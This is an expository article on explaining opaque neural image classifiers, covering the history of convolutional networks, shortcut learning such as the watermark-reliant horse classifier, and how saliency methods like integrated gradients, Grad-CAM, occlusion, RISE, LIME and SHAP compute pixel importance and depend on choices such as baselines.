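# Explaining opaque neural image classifiers: methods, evidence and remaining gaps

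## What an image classifier computes and why it was called a black box

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one score for each class on a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Since 2012, nearly all accurate classifiers have been neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose constants are set by training on labelled examples. By 2015, these networks could classify still photographs nearly as well as people. But the constants have no stated meanings, and reading them does not show why a network assigned a particular photograph to its class. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence try to explain such classifications using maps of important pixels, minimal parts of images, lists of human concepts and logical descriptions, but they disagree about which of these count as explanations.

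### From pixels to class scores

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is three numbers, for red, green and blue. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017; first published in 2012) described a network that takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. The network turns these numbers into class scores through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them with its own constants, called weights, and passes on a new list. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (Akhtar, 2023) represents the classifier as nested functions, f_L(Θ_L, … f_2(Θ_2, f_1(Θ_1, I)) …), where I is the image and Θ_1 stands for the weights of the first layer.

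Many of these layers are convolutions. A convolution slides a small window of weights, called the kernel, over its input. At each position it multiplies every number under the window by the matching weight and adds up the products. For example, a kernel with weights −1, 0 and +1 can slide over a row of pixels with brightness 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The first position gives 0 because the brightness is constant there. The next two give 0.8 because the window spans a change from dark to light, so this kernel is an edge detector. The layer then adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function, which in the 2012 network is f(x) = max(0, x). This function turns negative values into zero. The result is the activation of a hidden unit, or neuron, called "hidden" because it lies between input and output, where an outside observer does not see it. All the activations that one kernel produces across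 an image form a feature map.

The network applies the same kernel across the whole image because a detector useful in one corner is probably useful in another. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes a digit reader, LeNet-5, whose first layer has six kernels, each with 25 weights and one added constant. Because the layer reuses these 156 learned numbers across the image, it needs no others for its 122,304 connections.

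Later layers apply kernels to feature maps instead of pixels, so their units can respond to combinations of edges, and then to combinations of those. Pooling layers in between keep only the average or the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, which discards exact position. The final layers are fully connected, meaning that every unit uses every number in the layer before. The last of them produces a score, or logit, s_c for each class c, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The probability of class c is exp(s_c) divided by the sum of exp(s_j) over all classes j. A vision transformer, the main alternative design today, cuts the image into patches and mixes information between all of them, however far apart, in proportions it computes separately for each image.

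Training sets the weights. A loss function measures how far the outputs for the training images are from the correct labels. The gradient is the list of partial derivatives of that loss, one for each weight, and each derivative is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. The training program moves every weight a small step against the gradient, w ← w − ε ∂E/∂w, where E is the loss and ε the step size, and repeats this for many passes through the examples. Backpropagation makes this practical by computing all the derivatives in one sweep, applying the chain rule layer by layer from the output backwards. A sweep from a class score back to the pixels gives the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel. Many saliency maps, which are image-shaped arrays that score pixels by their importance, are built from these derivatives.

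### How their makers judged the early systems

The layered design is older than its success with backpropagation. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) proposed a network of alternating layers of S-cells and C-cells as a hypothesis about the visual cortex. Each S-cell responds to a feature at one place, and each C-cell responds when any of several neighbouring S-cells does, so a small shift of the pattern makes little difference. Fukushima trained the network without labels, presenting the digits 0 to 4 twenty times each on a 16 by 16 grid. Each digit then activated only one cell of the last layer, even when he moved it, distorted it or added noise. With all ten digits, the result depended critically on how he tuned the parameters.

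Researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories wanted a machine that could read zip codes on real envelopes, and they measured the share of digits it misread. *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits* (Denker, Gardner and colleagues, 1988) describes a system built largely by hand. It thinned the strokes, ran 49 hand-designed templates over the image, and passed the combined results to a small trained network. It misread about 6% of digits, or 1% of those it accepted when it rejected the 14% that were hardest to classify. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network that used no hand-designed templates and learned all its weights in training, from the pixels upwards. It misread 3.4% of digits. The test set included 700 printed digits, all of which the network read correctly, so its error rate on handwriting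 alone was about 4.6%. This was still lower than the 1988 system's error rate, and the network took far less engineering.

According to the 1998 paper, a classifier's error rate in actual use matters much more than its error rate on the training images. Researchers estimate it by counting mistakes on a test set, a collection of labelled images not used in training. LeNet-5 misread 0.95% of 10,000 test digits, and American banks were using it to read millions of cheques.

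How well a classifier's test error rate predicts its error rate in use depends on how closely the test images resemble the images it is used on. LeCun and colleagues had neat digits written by Census Bureau employees and messier ones written by high-school students. The agency that supplied them had intended the first group for training and the second for testing, but LeCun and colleagues mixed both groups into each set so that the result would not depend on the split. This is statistically sound, but it also means that any quirk common to the whole collection appears in both the training set and the test set, so counting test errors cannot reveal it.

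The 2012 network was also judged on accuracy. The contest used 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled web photographs, and counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among the model's top five. The winning entry, an average over seven networks, had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. In a prologue to the reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading conference had earlier rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because a neural network "provided no insight into how to design a vision system". They reply that hand design by someone who understands the domain does not scale as well as a general learning procedure with enough data. They were right about accuracy, but this does not answer the reviewers' complaint about insight. Few people minded at the time, because a post office needs digits read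 correctly and the contest ranked entries only by error.

### Features without names

One of the hand-made templates of 1988 has a few pixels at its centre that must be dark and, around them, a horseshoe of pixels that must be blank. Practically the only thing that fits is the right-hand end of a roughly horizontal stroke, and Denker and colleagues drew it for exactly that purpose. Nobody drew the kernels of 1989. Training moves a hidden unit's weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, and the loss refers only to the labels at the output. Names enter there and nowhere else. (LeNet-5 is a partial exception. Its last hidden layer has 84 units because its designers gave each character a target pattern that forms a small picture of it, 7 units wide and 12 high. They did so to help with strings of easily confused characters, and later networks did not keep the device.)

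Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, similarly compare trained networks with the texture measures that were common before deep learning. A formula defines each texture measure, so a person can tell what a high value for entropy or contrast means, whereas somebody has to work out what a high activation in a trained network means.

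Some researchers did look inside their networks. Fukushima printed the response of every cell in his network to a "4". He also drew a diagram in which one group of cells detects the peak of an "A", but he warned that it was only an example and that training need not produce those detectors. Krizhevsky and colleagues printed all 96 kernels of their first layer, which show stripes at various angles and blobs of colour. They also took test photographs and found the training images with the most similar activations in the last hidden layer. The matches showed the same kind of object, such as a dog or an elephant, in quite different poses. This is fair evidence that the deep layers encode something about the kind of object, but it doesn't show which unit encodes what. First-layer kernels can be printed as pictures because their weights apply to colours. A fourth-layer kernel applies to 192 channels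 of other activations, so it can't be printed in the same way.

Other researchers in the 1990s tried to turn trained networks into rules. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik (1993) sorted a unit's incoming weights into groups of similar size and rewrote the unit as a condition of the form "at least M of these N things are true". Mark Craven and Shavlik's program TREPAN (1996) queried a network on many inputs, some of them artificial, and grew a decision tree to reproduce its answers without examining its internals. They scored the tree by its fidelity, the share of cases on which tree and network agreed. This score foreshadows much of the later debate about explanations. The inputs in this work mostly already meant something to people, such as a patient's test results or the base at one position in a strand of DNA. Rules extracted in the same way from an image classifier would refer to the brightness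 of individual pixels, which would not help a reader understand the classifier.

### Three sources of opacity

An opaque system, or black box, is one whose user cannot tell how or why its inputs lead to its outputs. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, use the term for any map from inputs to outputs, typically one produced by an opaque learning process. The term covers at least three different problems, and solving one may not help with the others.

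The simplest kind of opacity is secrecy. A company sells access to a classifier but keeps the weights private, so a customer who submits a photograph sees only a list of scores. Publishing the weights removes this kind of opacity. Anyone can now download the weights of a network of the 2012 design, inspect every number and repeat every step, but hardly anyone would say that this explains the network.

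The 2012 network's size is one possible reason it was called a black box. It has 60 million weights, and reading them at one per second, without sleep, would take almost two years. Its first layer alone performs about 105 million multiplications for a single photograph. No one can follow that many steps in their head or check them by hand.

Size is not the only reason these networks are hard to explain, as the 1989 digit reader shows. It has 2,578 independent weights, which a person could read in three quarters of an hour, and 98,442 connections, which a person could work through by hand for one image in a week. Le Cun and colleagues knew every detail of the network, but not what its parts meant. They traced about half of its errors to digits that had been badly separated and another quarter to wrong labels. Some of the remaining images were ambiguous to people too, but in a few cases the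 network went wrong "for no discernible reason". Someone who repeated the calculation by hand would get the same wrong answer and still could not explain it.

An even simpler system also supports this point. The 1998 comparisons by LeCun and colleagues included a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight for each digit and adds up the results. It has 7,850 free parameters, three times as many as the 1989 network, but each is easy to interpret. For example, a weight can show how much ink at one spot counts for or against a seven. The classifier got 12% of the digits wrong. Conversely, a rule base with a million entries in English would be too long for anyone to understand as a whole, though each entry would make sense.

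A unit with no stated meaning may still have one. The stripes in the first layer of the 2012 network are easy to name after the fact, but experiments are needed to find out whether deeper units can be named too. Opacity also depends on the user. In *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) count a simple linear regression as interpretable to a reasonably skilled user, but add that its weights will probably mean nothing to a layperson. Derek Doran, Sarah Schulz and Tarek Besold go further, classifying systems into four kinds by what each offers its user.

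### The horse and the watermark

Not knowing how a classifier reaches its answers matters even when its error rate is low. The best-known example is a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs from the website Flickr, which recognised horses well. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) computed which parts of the image its scores depended on. For many horse pictures, it was a source tag, a line of text at the edge that appeared on about a fifth of the horse images. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it returned "horse".

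The test set came from the same website and included the same tags, so the shortcut raised the classifier's score. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do sums around 1900 but was responding to the people who questioned it. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that such a predictor does well on its test set but will fail in use, where photos of horses carry no copyright notice, and that an explanation can sometimes reveal the shortcut from a single image.

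This classifier was not a neural network. It used Fisher vectors, which summarise an image by comparing small patches of it with a vocabulary of typical patches. The runner-up in the 2012 ImageNet contest used the same kind of method. Shortcuts are therefore a hazard of learning from examples in general, including for neural networks. Dalal and colleagues review cases in which networks identified, almost perfectly, the hospital that had produced a chest X-ray. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, this influenced the diagnosis. In another case, a model trained on only eight background pixels from photographs of plant leaves reached 49% accuracy, compared with 2.6% for guessing.

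The eight-pixel result proves that the photographs' backgrounds reveal the class, but not that a network trained on whole leaves relies on the background, since it may have found a better cue. The horse case is stronger evidence of reliance because the experimenters changed the cue and the output changed with it. Using context is not always a fault. Boats are usually on water, so a person who glimpses a white triangle on a lake can reasonably guess that it is a sail, but a classifier that relies on water may miss a boat on a trailer. Whether a cue is useful context or a shortcut depends on the intended task, and the network's weights do not contain that information.

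### Kinds of explanation

The remedies that researchers have proposed differ in scope, in when they come in, and in what they are answerable to.

A global explanation is a claim about how a classifier behaves on all images, for instance that rotating an image never changes the output. A local explanation, as Fong and Vedaldi define it, is a rule that predicts the response of the classifier f to images close to a particular image x₀. The simplest such rule is the linear approximation f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀) · (x − x₀), where ∇f(x₀) is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. The finding about the source tag began as a series of local explanations and became a global one only when the same pattern appeared in many images.

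A post hoc method explains a trained classifier without changing it. Akhtar describes the usual aim as a function that takes the classifier and an image and returns one weight for each pixel. Some post hoc methods use the activations and gradients inside the network, while others only submit altered images and record the scores. The alternative is to build the explanation into the classifier, either by designing some of its layers to be interpretable or by training an explanatory module with it. Gyevnar and colleagues hold that explanations drawn directly from the workings of an interpretable system are truthful by design, while post hoc ones may distort the real causes. That claim is too strong for some built-in methods because, as Akhtar points out, an added module may end up encoding its own behaviour instead of explaining the classifier's.

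Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Fong and Vedaldi treat an explanation as a rule Q about the classifier's outputs and define its unfaithfulness as the expected rate at which Q is false. For a robin classifier, one such rule is "it answers yes exactly when the picture shows a robin". This rule is false exactly when the classifier errs, so it is highly faithful if the classifier is good. But it is nearly useless to someone who already knows what the classifier is for, so Fong and Vedaldi also ask that explanations be informative. Their measure covers only what the classifier outputs, not how it computes those outputs, so a rule could predict every output correctly and still describe a mechanism that the network does not have.

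Plausibility is how far an explanation looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. It is close to what Gyevnar and colleagues, following the computer scientist Tim Miller, call justification, an account of why a decision is good that need not describe how the system reached it. For example, a self-driving car that stops for a pedestrian may correctly report that stopping was lawful and safe, without describing how it got from the camera image to the decision to brake. The horse example shows the difference between plausibility and faithfulness most clearly. For the tagged pictures, it is plausible but false that the classifier recognised the head and the legs. It responded to the text in the corner, although that explanation sounds like a malfunction in the explaining software.

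## How saliency maps measure the importance of pixels

Lapuschkin and colleagues used saliency maps to trace the horse classifier's answers to the source tag. Most saliency maps look alike, with a coloured overlay on the photograph that is brightest where the pixel values in the map are highest, but methods calculate those values differently. Some measure how the classifier's score responds to a slight change in a pixel, some divide the score among the pixels, and some remove part of the image and record how much the score falls.

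Let f(x) be the score of one class for an image x, let x_i be one of the numbers in the image, and let x′ be the baseline, a reference image such as a black one. The sensitivity of the score to x_i is the derivative ∂f/∂x_i. The share of x_i is a number a_i such that all the shares add up to f(x) − f(x′). The effect of removing x_i is the drop in score when x′_i replaces it and the rest of the image stays the same.

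These quantities differ even for a linear classifier, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b. The sensitivity to a pixel is its weight, while its share relative to black is its weight times its brightness. A dim pixel with weight 5 and brightness 0.1 therefore has a higher sensitivity than a bright one with weight 1 and brightness 0.9 (5 versus 1), but a smaller share (0.5 versus 0.9). The effect of removing a pixel equals its share in a linear classifier, but the two differ in a neural network because the effect of one pixel depends on the others.

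The score can be divided among the input numbers in infinitely many ways. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, the shares must add up to the score, which gives only one equation for as many unknowns as there are input numbers. Each method adds assumptions to choose one division.

### The gradient and saturation

The simplest saliency map is the gradient. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used one pass of backpropagation to find the derivative of a network's score for a chosen class with respect to every number in a photograph. At each pixel, they kept the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels, max(|∂f/∂red|, |∂f/∂green|, |∂f/∂blue|). They reasoned that the size of a weight marks a pixel's importance in a linear classifier, and that near any particular image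 a network behaves roughly like a linear classifier whose weights are the gradient. A tiny change to a pixel with a high value would change the score a lot, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object.

Fong and Vedaldi object that this reading fails for linear classifiers, the case that inspired it. The gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, which is the same for every image. A linear digit classifier would produce the same map for "seven" whether the image showed a seven, a two or nothing at all. They suggest instead measuring how the score changes as pixels fade out. If each pixel x_i is multiplied by m_i, which equals 1 in the original image, then the derivative of the score f with respect to m_i is x_i × ∂f/∂x_i. This quantity, called gradient times input, does depend on the image, but it is always zero for a black pixel.

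Other early methods change the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at any hidden unit that the function max(0, x) has set to zero. A deconvolutional network blocks negative signals instead, and guided backpropagation blocks both. The pictures are sharper, but they can no longer show evidence against a class. They may also depend little on which class is being explained. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found in *Grad-CAM* that guided backpropagation gave nearly the same picture for "cat" as for "dog" in a photograph of both animals.

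A more basic problem with gradients is that they can be zero even for an input that determines the score. For example, the network f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) has one input and one hidden unit. Its score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient is therefore 0, and so is gradient times input, even though setting x to 0 would lower the score to 0. This is called saturation, and it is likely wherever a classifier has more evidence than it needs, because slightly changing any one piece of evidence then doesn't affect the score.

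### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid flat regions by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the image:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

To compute this, a program makes a series of images that fade in from the baseline and finds the gradient for each. It then averages each pixel's gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value. In the example with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, where the function is flat. The average gradient is 1/2, so the result is 2 × 1/2 = 1.

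Both numbers are right. The gradient of 0 means that a slight change to this input would not change the score. The integrated gradient of 1 means that this input accounts for 1 point of the score's rise from the baseline. Checking whether a camera's noise could flip a decision requires the gradient, but integrated gradients are better for finding out what the decision is based on.

Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, meaning the values for all the pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′). This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus and lets users check the arithmetic. In the example, five evenly spaced steps fall at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Only the first two have a gradient of 1, so the estimate is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 steps, it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, and they advise adding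 steps until the sum is close enough.

Another property is linearity. If a score is a weighted sum of two others, a × f₁ + b × f₂, its map is the same weighted sum of their maps. This is useful for comparing classes, because the map for "horse rather than cow" is the horse map minus the cow map. The signed gradient is also linear, but the map of Simonyan and colleagues is not, because it discards signs.

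Sundararajan and colleagues chose their method by such properties, or axioms, because they could not think of an experiment that would show whether a bad result came from the explanation, the classifier or the odd images that experiments create. One axiom, sensitivity, requires that if the image and the baseline differ in only one input and get different scores, that input gets a nonzero value. The gradient violates this axiom, as the saturated network shows. Another, implementation invariance, requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same map. They also argued that only methods that follow a path from baseline to image have a certain set of these properties, and that only the straight path always treats interchangeable inputs alike.

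Other researchers later found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) repaired the claims in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, with four new proofs that integrated gradients is the only method within a certain class that satisfies a given set of axioms. One set consists of linearity, completeness, a zero value for any input that the function ignores, and a monotonicity condition on symmetric inputs. The proofs establish how to divide the score for a given baseline if one accepts the axioms, but they do not show how to choose the baseline. Wang and colleagues also warn that a map can satisfy the usual axioms without being useful.

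Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Lapuschkin and colleagues used on the horse pictures, also divides the score, but does so layer by layer. It starts with the output score and distributes it to the units below in proportion to what each contributed. In the basic rule, unit i with activation a_i receives R_i = Σ_j R_j × a_i w_ij / Σ_h a_h w_hj, where w_ij is the weight from unit i to unit j in the layer above and R_j is the amount unit j distributes. Variants of the rule treat positive and negative contributions differently or keep the denominator away from zero. Wang and colleagues note that one common variant gives the same result as gradient times input, up to scaling, if one ignores the term that stabilises the division.

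Sundararajan and colleagues criticise the method for breaking implementation invariance, showing two small networks that compute the same function but get different maps. How serious this is depends on the map's purpose. If the map is meant to explain which inputs produce which outputs, the difference is an error. But two networks can reach the same answers by different mechanisms, and a method that must give them the same map cannot show which mechanism a network uses.

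### Class activation maps

The methods so far score individual pixels. Class activation mapping scores the cells of the last feature maps, which are far coarser. For one kind of network, it divides the score exactly among these cells without a baseline image. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) used networks of this kind, in which the last convolutional layer feeds into global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average, followed by one linear layer.

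Suppose the last convolutional layer produces feature maps A_1, A_2 and so on, each a grid of H by W cells, and let A_k(u,v) be the activation of map k at cell (u,v). The score of class c is a weighted sum of the averages plus a constant, called the bias:

s_c = b_c + Σ_k w_kc × (1/HW) Σ_{u,v} A_k(u,v)

This formula adds over the cells first and over the feature maps second. Sums can go in either order, so it is equally true that

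s_c − b_c = (1/HW) Σ_{u,v} M_c(u,v), where M_c(u,v) = Σ_k w_kc A_k(u,v).

The grid M_c is the class activation map. Its cells add up to HW × (s_c − b_c), so the map is the score, minus its bias, spread over the grid. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero and enlarged the map to the size of the photograph.

For example, suppose a two-by-two grid has two feature maps. The first has activation 4 in the top left cell and 0 elsewhere, and the second has 2 in both bottom cells and 0 in the top ones. Both maps average 1. With weights 3 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, the score is 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. The class activation map has 12 in the top left cell, 0 in the top right, and −2 in each bottom cell. These values add up to 8, which is the number of cells times the score minus the bias, or 4 × (2.5 − 0.5).

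Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, infer from this identity that a doctor may take a bright map as a second piece of evidence for a confident diagnosis, even though both come from the same activations and weights. The map does give the doctor new information by showing where the evidence lies, but the identity does not settle whether that location indicates anything about the diagnosis's correctness.

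The identity is exact for cells but not for pixels, because a cell's activation in a deep network depends on an area of the photograph much larger than the square beneath it, sometimes on the whole photograph. Enlarging the map treats each cell as if it responded only to that square. The map also doesn't uniquely explain the softmax probabilities. Adding the same number to channel k's weight for every class (w_k1, w_k2 and so on) changes all the scores equally, which leaves the probabilities the same but changes every class activation map. A map that accounts exactly for a class's score is therefore only one of many consistent with the same probability.

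Many networks have no global average pooling, and Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild and retrain theirs, at a cost of one or two percentage points of accuracy in most cases. Selvaraju and colleagues removed this requirement with Grad-CAM, which obtains the weights from gradients:

α_k = (1/HW) Σ_{u,v} ∂s_c/∂A_k(u,v), and L(u,v) = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k(u,v))

Grad-CAM runs the image through the network and computes the gradient of the class score at the chosen convolutional layer. It averages the gradient over each feature map, sums the feature maps using these averages as weights, and sets negative cells to zero. If the network ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, the derivative with respect to A_k(u,v) is w_kc/HW at every cell, so Grad-CAM gives the class activation map divided by HW, with negative cells set to zero. On eight radiographs, Chapagai and colleagues found that the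 two maps agreed to within 0.000016 after rescaling, where the highest value was 31.25.

Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative cells because these probably belong to other classes, and their maps located objects less well without this step. But removing them also hides evidence against the class. In the two-by-two example, Grad-CAM would keep only the top left cell, so the map would not show that the bottom half of the image had counted against the class.

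In other networks the gradient varies from cell to cell, and averaging it loses information. Suppose activity in the left half of a feature map raises the score and activity in the right half lowers it equally. The average gradient is zero, so that feature map contributes nothing to the explanation. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, prove that Grad-CAM's single weight per feature map never approximates the gradient better than the best-fitting pattern of equal complexity, and normally does worse. An older variant, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient before summing, which keeps the left and right halves separate. The method proposed in *SVD-Fusion CAM* also keeps a weight for every cell, but retains only the strongest patterns in the gradients.

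### Removing parts of the image

Occlusion measures the importance of each part of an image by sliding a patch across it, running the classifier on each altered image, and assigning the drop in score to the area under the patch. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used occlusion in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). It needs no gradients or access to the network's interior. Moving a patch of 64 by 64 pixels 8 pixels at a time over an image of 224 by 224 takes 21 × 21 = 441 runs of the classifier.

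Occlusion directly measures the effect of removing part of an image, but only one patch at a time. If a dog's face and tail are each enough for the classifier to recognize the dog, covering just one leaves the score unchanged, so both seem unimportant. Several methods therefore remove many parts at once, in varying combinations.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover random parts of the image. They define the importance of a pixel as the expected score over all random masks that leave the pixel visible, E[f(x ⊙ M) | M_i = 1], where f is the classifier's score, M is the mask and x ⊙ M is the image with the masked pixels dimmed. To estimate it, their program runs the classifier on many randomly masked images and adds up the masks, each weighted by the score it got. It then divides by the number of masks and by the average visibility of a pixel. Each mask starts as a 7 by 7 grid of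 cells that are on or off with equal probability. The program enlarges the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image and crops it at a random offset. Masking every pixel independently would require far more samples and produce speckled images that might disrupt the classifier's output. Even with the grid, Petsiuk and colleagues needed 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, and some of their maps were still noisy.

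*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the same quantity as the average prediction when a pixel is included. Under this definition, a pixel that the classifier ignores completely gets the average score over all masks rather than zero, because its visibility doesn't affect the prediction. The brightness of a region in a RISE map therefore shows only how much it mattered relative to other regions in the same map.

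LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model to the results of such removals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar colour. Their program greys out random selections of superpixels, runs the classifier on each altered image z, and records which superpixels were present as a list z′ of ones and zeros. It then looks for a linear function g(z′) = w · z′ that minimises

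Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²),

where D is the distance between the altered image and the original, so that images close to the original count for more. The program keeps at most K superpixels, which it selects with a standard procedure for sparse regression, and the fitted weights are the explanation. The number K is a limit on what a reader can take in, and Ribeiro and colleagues set it to 10 for photographs. They also suggest reporting how well the linear function fits, since a poor fit means that no short list of weights describes the classifier near this image. Some behaviour escapes the method entirely. If a classifier calls a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint, for instance, no superpixel is responsible.

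Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which borrows its rule from the theory of cooperative games. The players are the pixels or superpixels, and v(S) is the score when only the set S is present. Starting from nothing, one adds the players in some order and credits each with the change in score at the moment it joins. The Shapley value is a player's average credit over all possible orders:

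φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

Here d is the number of players and S runs over all sets that leave out i. The values satisfy completeness, because the credits in each order add up to the full change in score. Lundberg and Lee proved that these are the only values that add up in this way and also have certain other desirable properties. Fitting a linear function as LIME does, but with particular weights in place of π, yields the same values.

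The calculation is infeasible for single pixels. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 of them, and Sundararajan and colleagues note that even one order would take 10,000 runs of the classifier. Programs instead use a few dozen segments, sample the orders, or estimate the values another way. Chapagai and colleagues used an estimator that averages gradients between the image and 50 other radiographs, so their "SHAP" maps are related to integrated gradients.

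Two functions of two pixels show how much the methods differ. The first, from Sundararajan and colleagues, is min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, where both pixels are needed. The second is a two-input version of the saturated function above, 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where either pixel alone is enough. Both functions output 1 at these inputs, the baseline is zero, and RISE keeps each pixel with probability 1/2.

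| Method | Both pixels needed | Either pixel enough |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Occlusion, one pixel at a time | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| RISE | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 1 |
| RISE, for a third pixel that has no effect | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The table omits LIME because its result depends on how much weight it gives to distant samples. Where both pixels are needed, integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path and so limits the score. Shapley values split the credit because neither pixel raises the score alone. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". Occlusion values add up to 2 when both pixels are needed and to 0 when either is enough, although the score is 1 in both cases, so they should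 not be read as shares of the score. Shapley values are the same in both columns, so they do not distinguish two necessary pixels from two interchangeable ones. Methods that search for the smallest region sufficient for a classification address that distinction directly.

### Choices that change the map

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of this kind depends on choices its users rarely see, such as the baseline, the path or the meaning of an absent feature. They want studies to report these choices with the map. Most software has default settings, so a user can make all of these choices without knowing it.

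The choice of baseline can even determine whether a pixel counts for or against a class. In a linear classifier, a pixel with weight 2 and brightness 0.3 contributes 2 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.6 relative to black, but 2 × (0.3 − 1) = −1.4 relative to white. With a black baseline, integrated gradients give zero to every black pixel, however much the classifier relies on it. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues describe a network that apparently mistook a black sheep for a cow. If it did so because of the wool's colour, a map with a black baseline would leave out the blackest wool.

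Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. The second condition matters because a photograph of a microscope with a tiny adversarial change may also score zero for "elephant", and the map would then partly reflect the microscope. A black image and random noise both meet these conditions, and the team favours black mainly because it may show edges more cleanly. Another common option is a blurred copy of the photograph. Blurring hardly alters a clear blue sky, so this baseline gives the sky almost no credit even if the classifier relies on its colour. A set of ordinary images can also serve as the baseline, as in the radiograph study, but features that most of them share will tend to earn little credit.

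Methods that remove regions face the same problem, because they must choose what to put in place of the removed pixels. Fong and Vedaldi list three options: replace each masked pixel with a constant colour, replace it with random noise, or blur it. With a constant colour, the new value of pixel u is m(u) × x(u) + (1 − m(u)) × μ, where m(u) is between 0 and 1 and μ is an average colour. A constant fill creates sharp edges that were not in the photograph. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval window of visible pixels on a plain background, which a classifier may take for a balloon. Blur avoids such edges, but a small blurred region still holds enough colour and context for a good classifier to guess what was there, so removing it seems to have no effect. Even a fill value of zero is ambiguous, because in a network whose inputs run from −1 to 1, such as the vision transformer of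 Chapagai and colleagues, zero is mid-grey instead of black.

Missing pixels can also be filled in with or without regard to the visible ones. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two definitions of the score v(S) when only the pixels in S are present. The interventional value keeps those pixels and draws the others from a reference set, whether or not they fit together. The conditional value is the average score over images that agree with the visible pixels, E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The two are equal only if the pixels are statistically independent, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph never are. Computing the interventional value may require running the classifier on images unlike any in its training set, such as half a dog combined with half a radiograph. The conditional value avoids this but requires a good model of what photographs look like, and errors in that model affect the map. The conditional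 value can also give credit to a pixel that the classifier ignores, because that pixel helps to predict others that the classifier uses.

The size of the removed region determines which evidence a map can show. A 64 by 64 pixel patch covers 8% of a 224 by 224 image. It may hide a whole face and show that the classifier needs it, but it cannot show whether the eyes or the mouth mattered. A smaller patch would locate the evidence more precisely, but may miss evidence that appears twice, because the other copy stays visible. LIME gives all pixels in a superpixel the same weight, and superpixels follow colour boundaries. A white dog on snow may fall in the same superpixel as the snow, in which case LIME cannot weight them separately.

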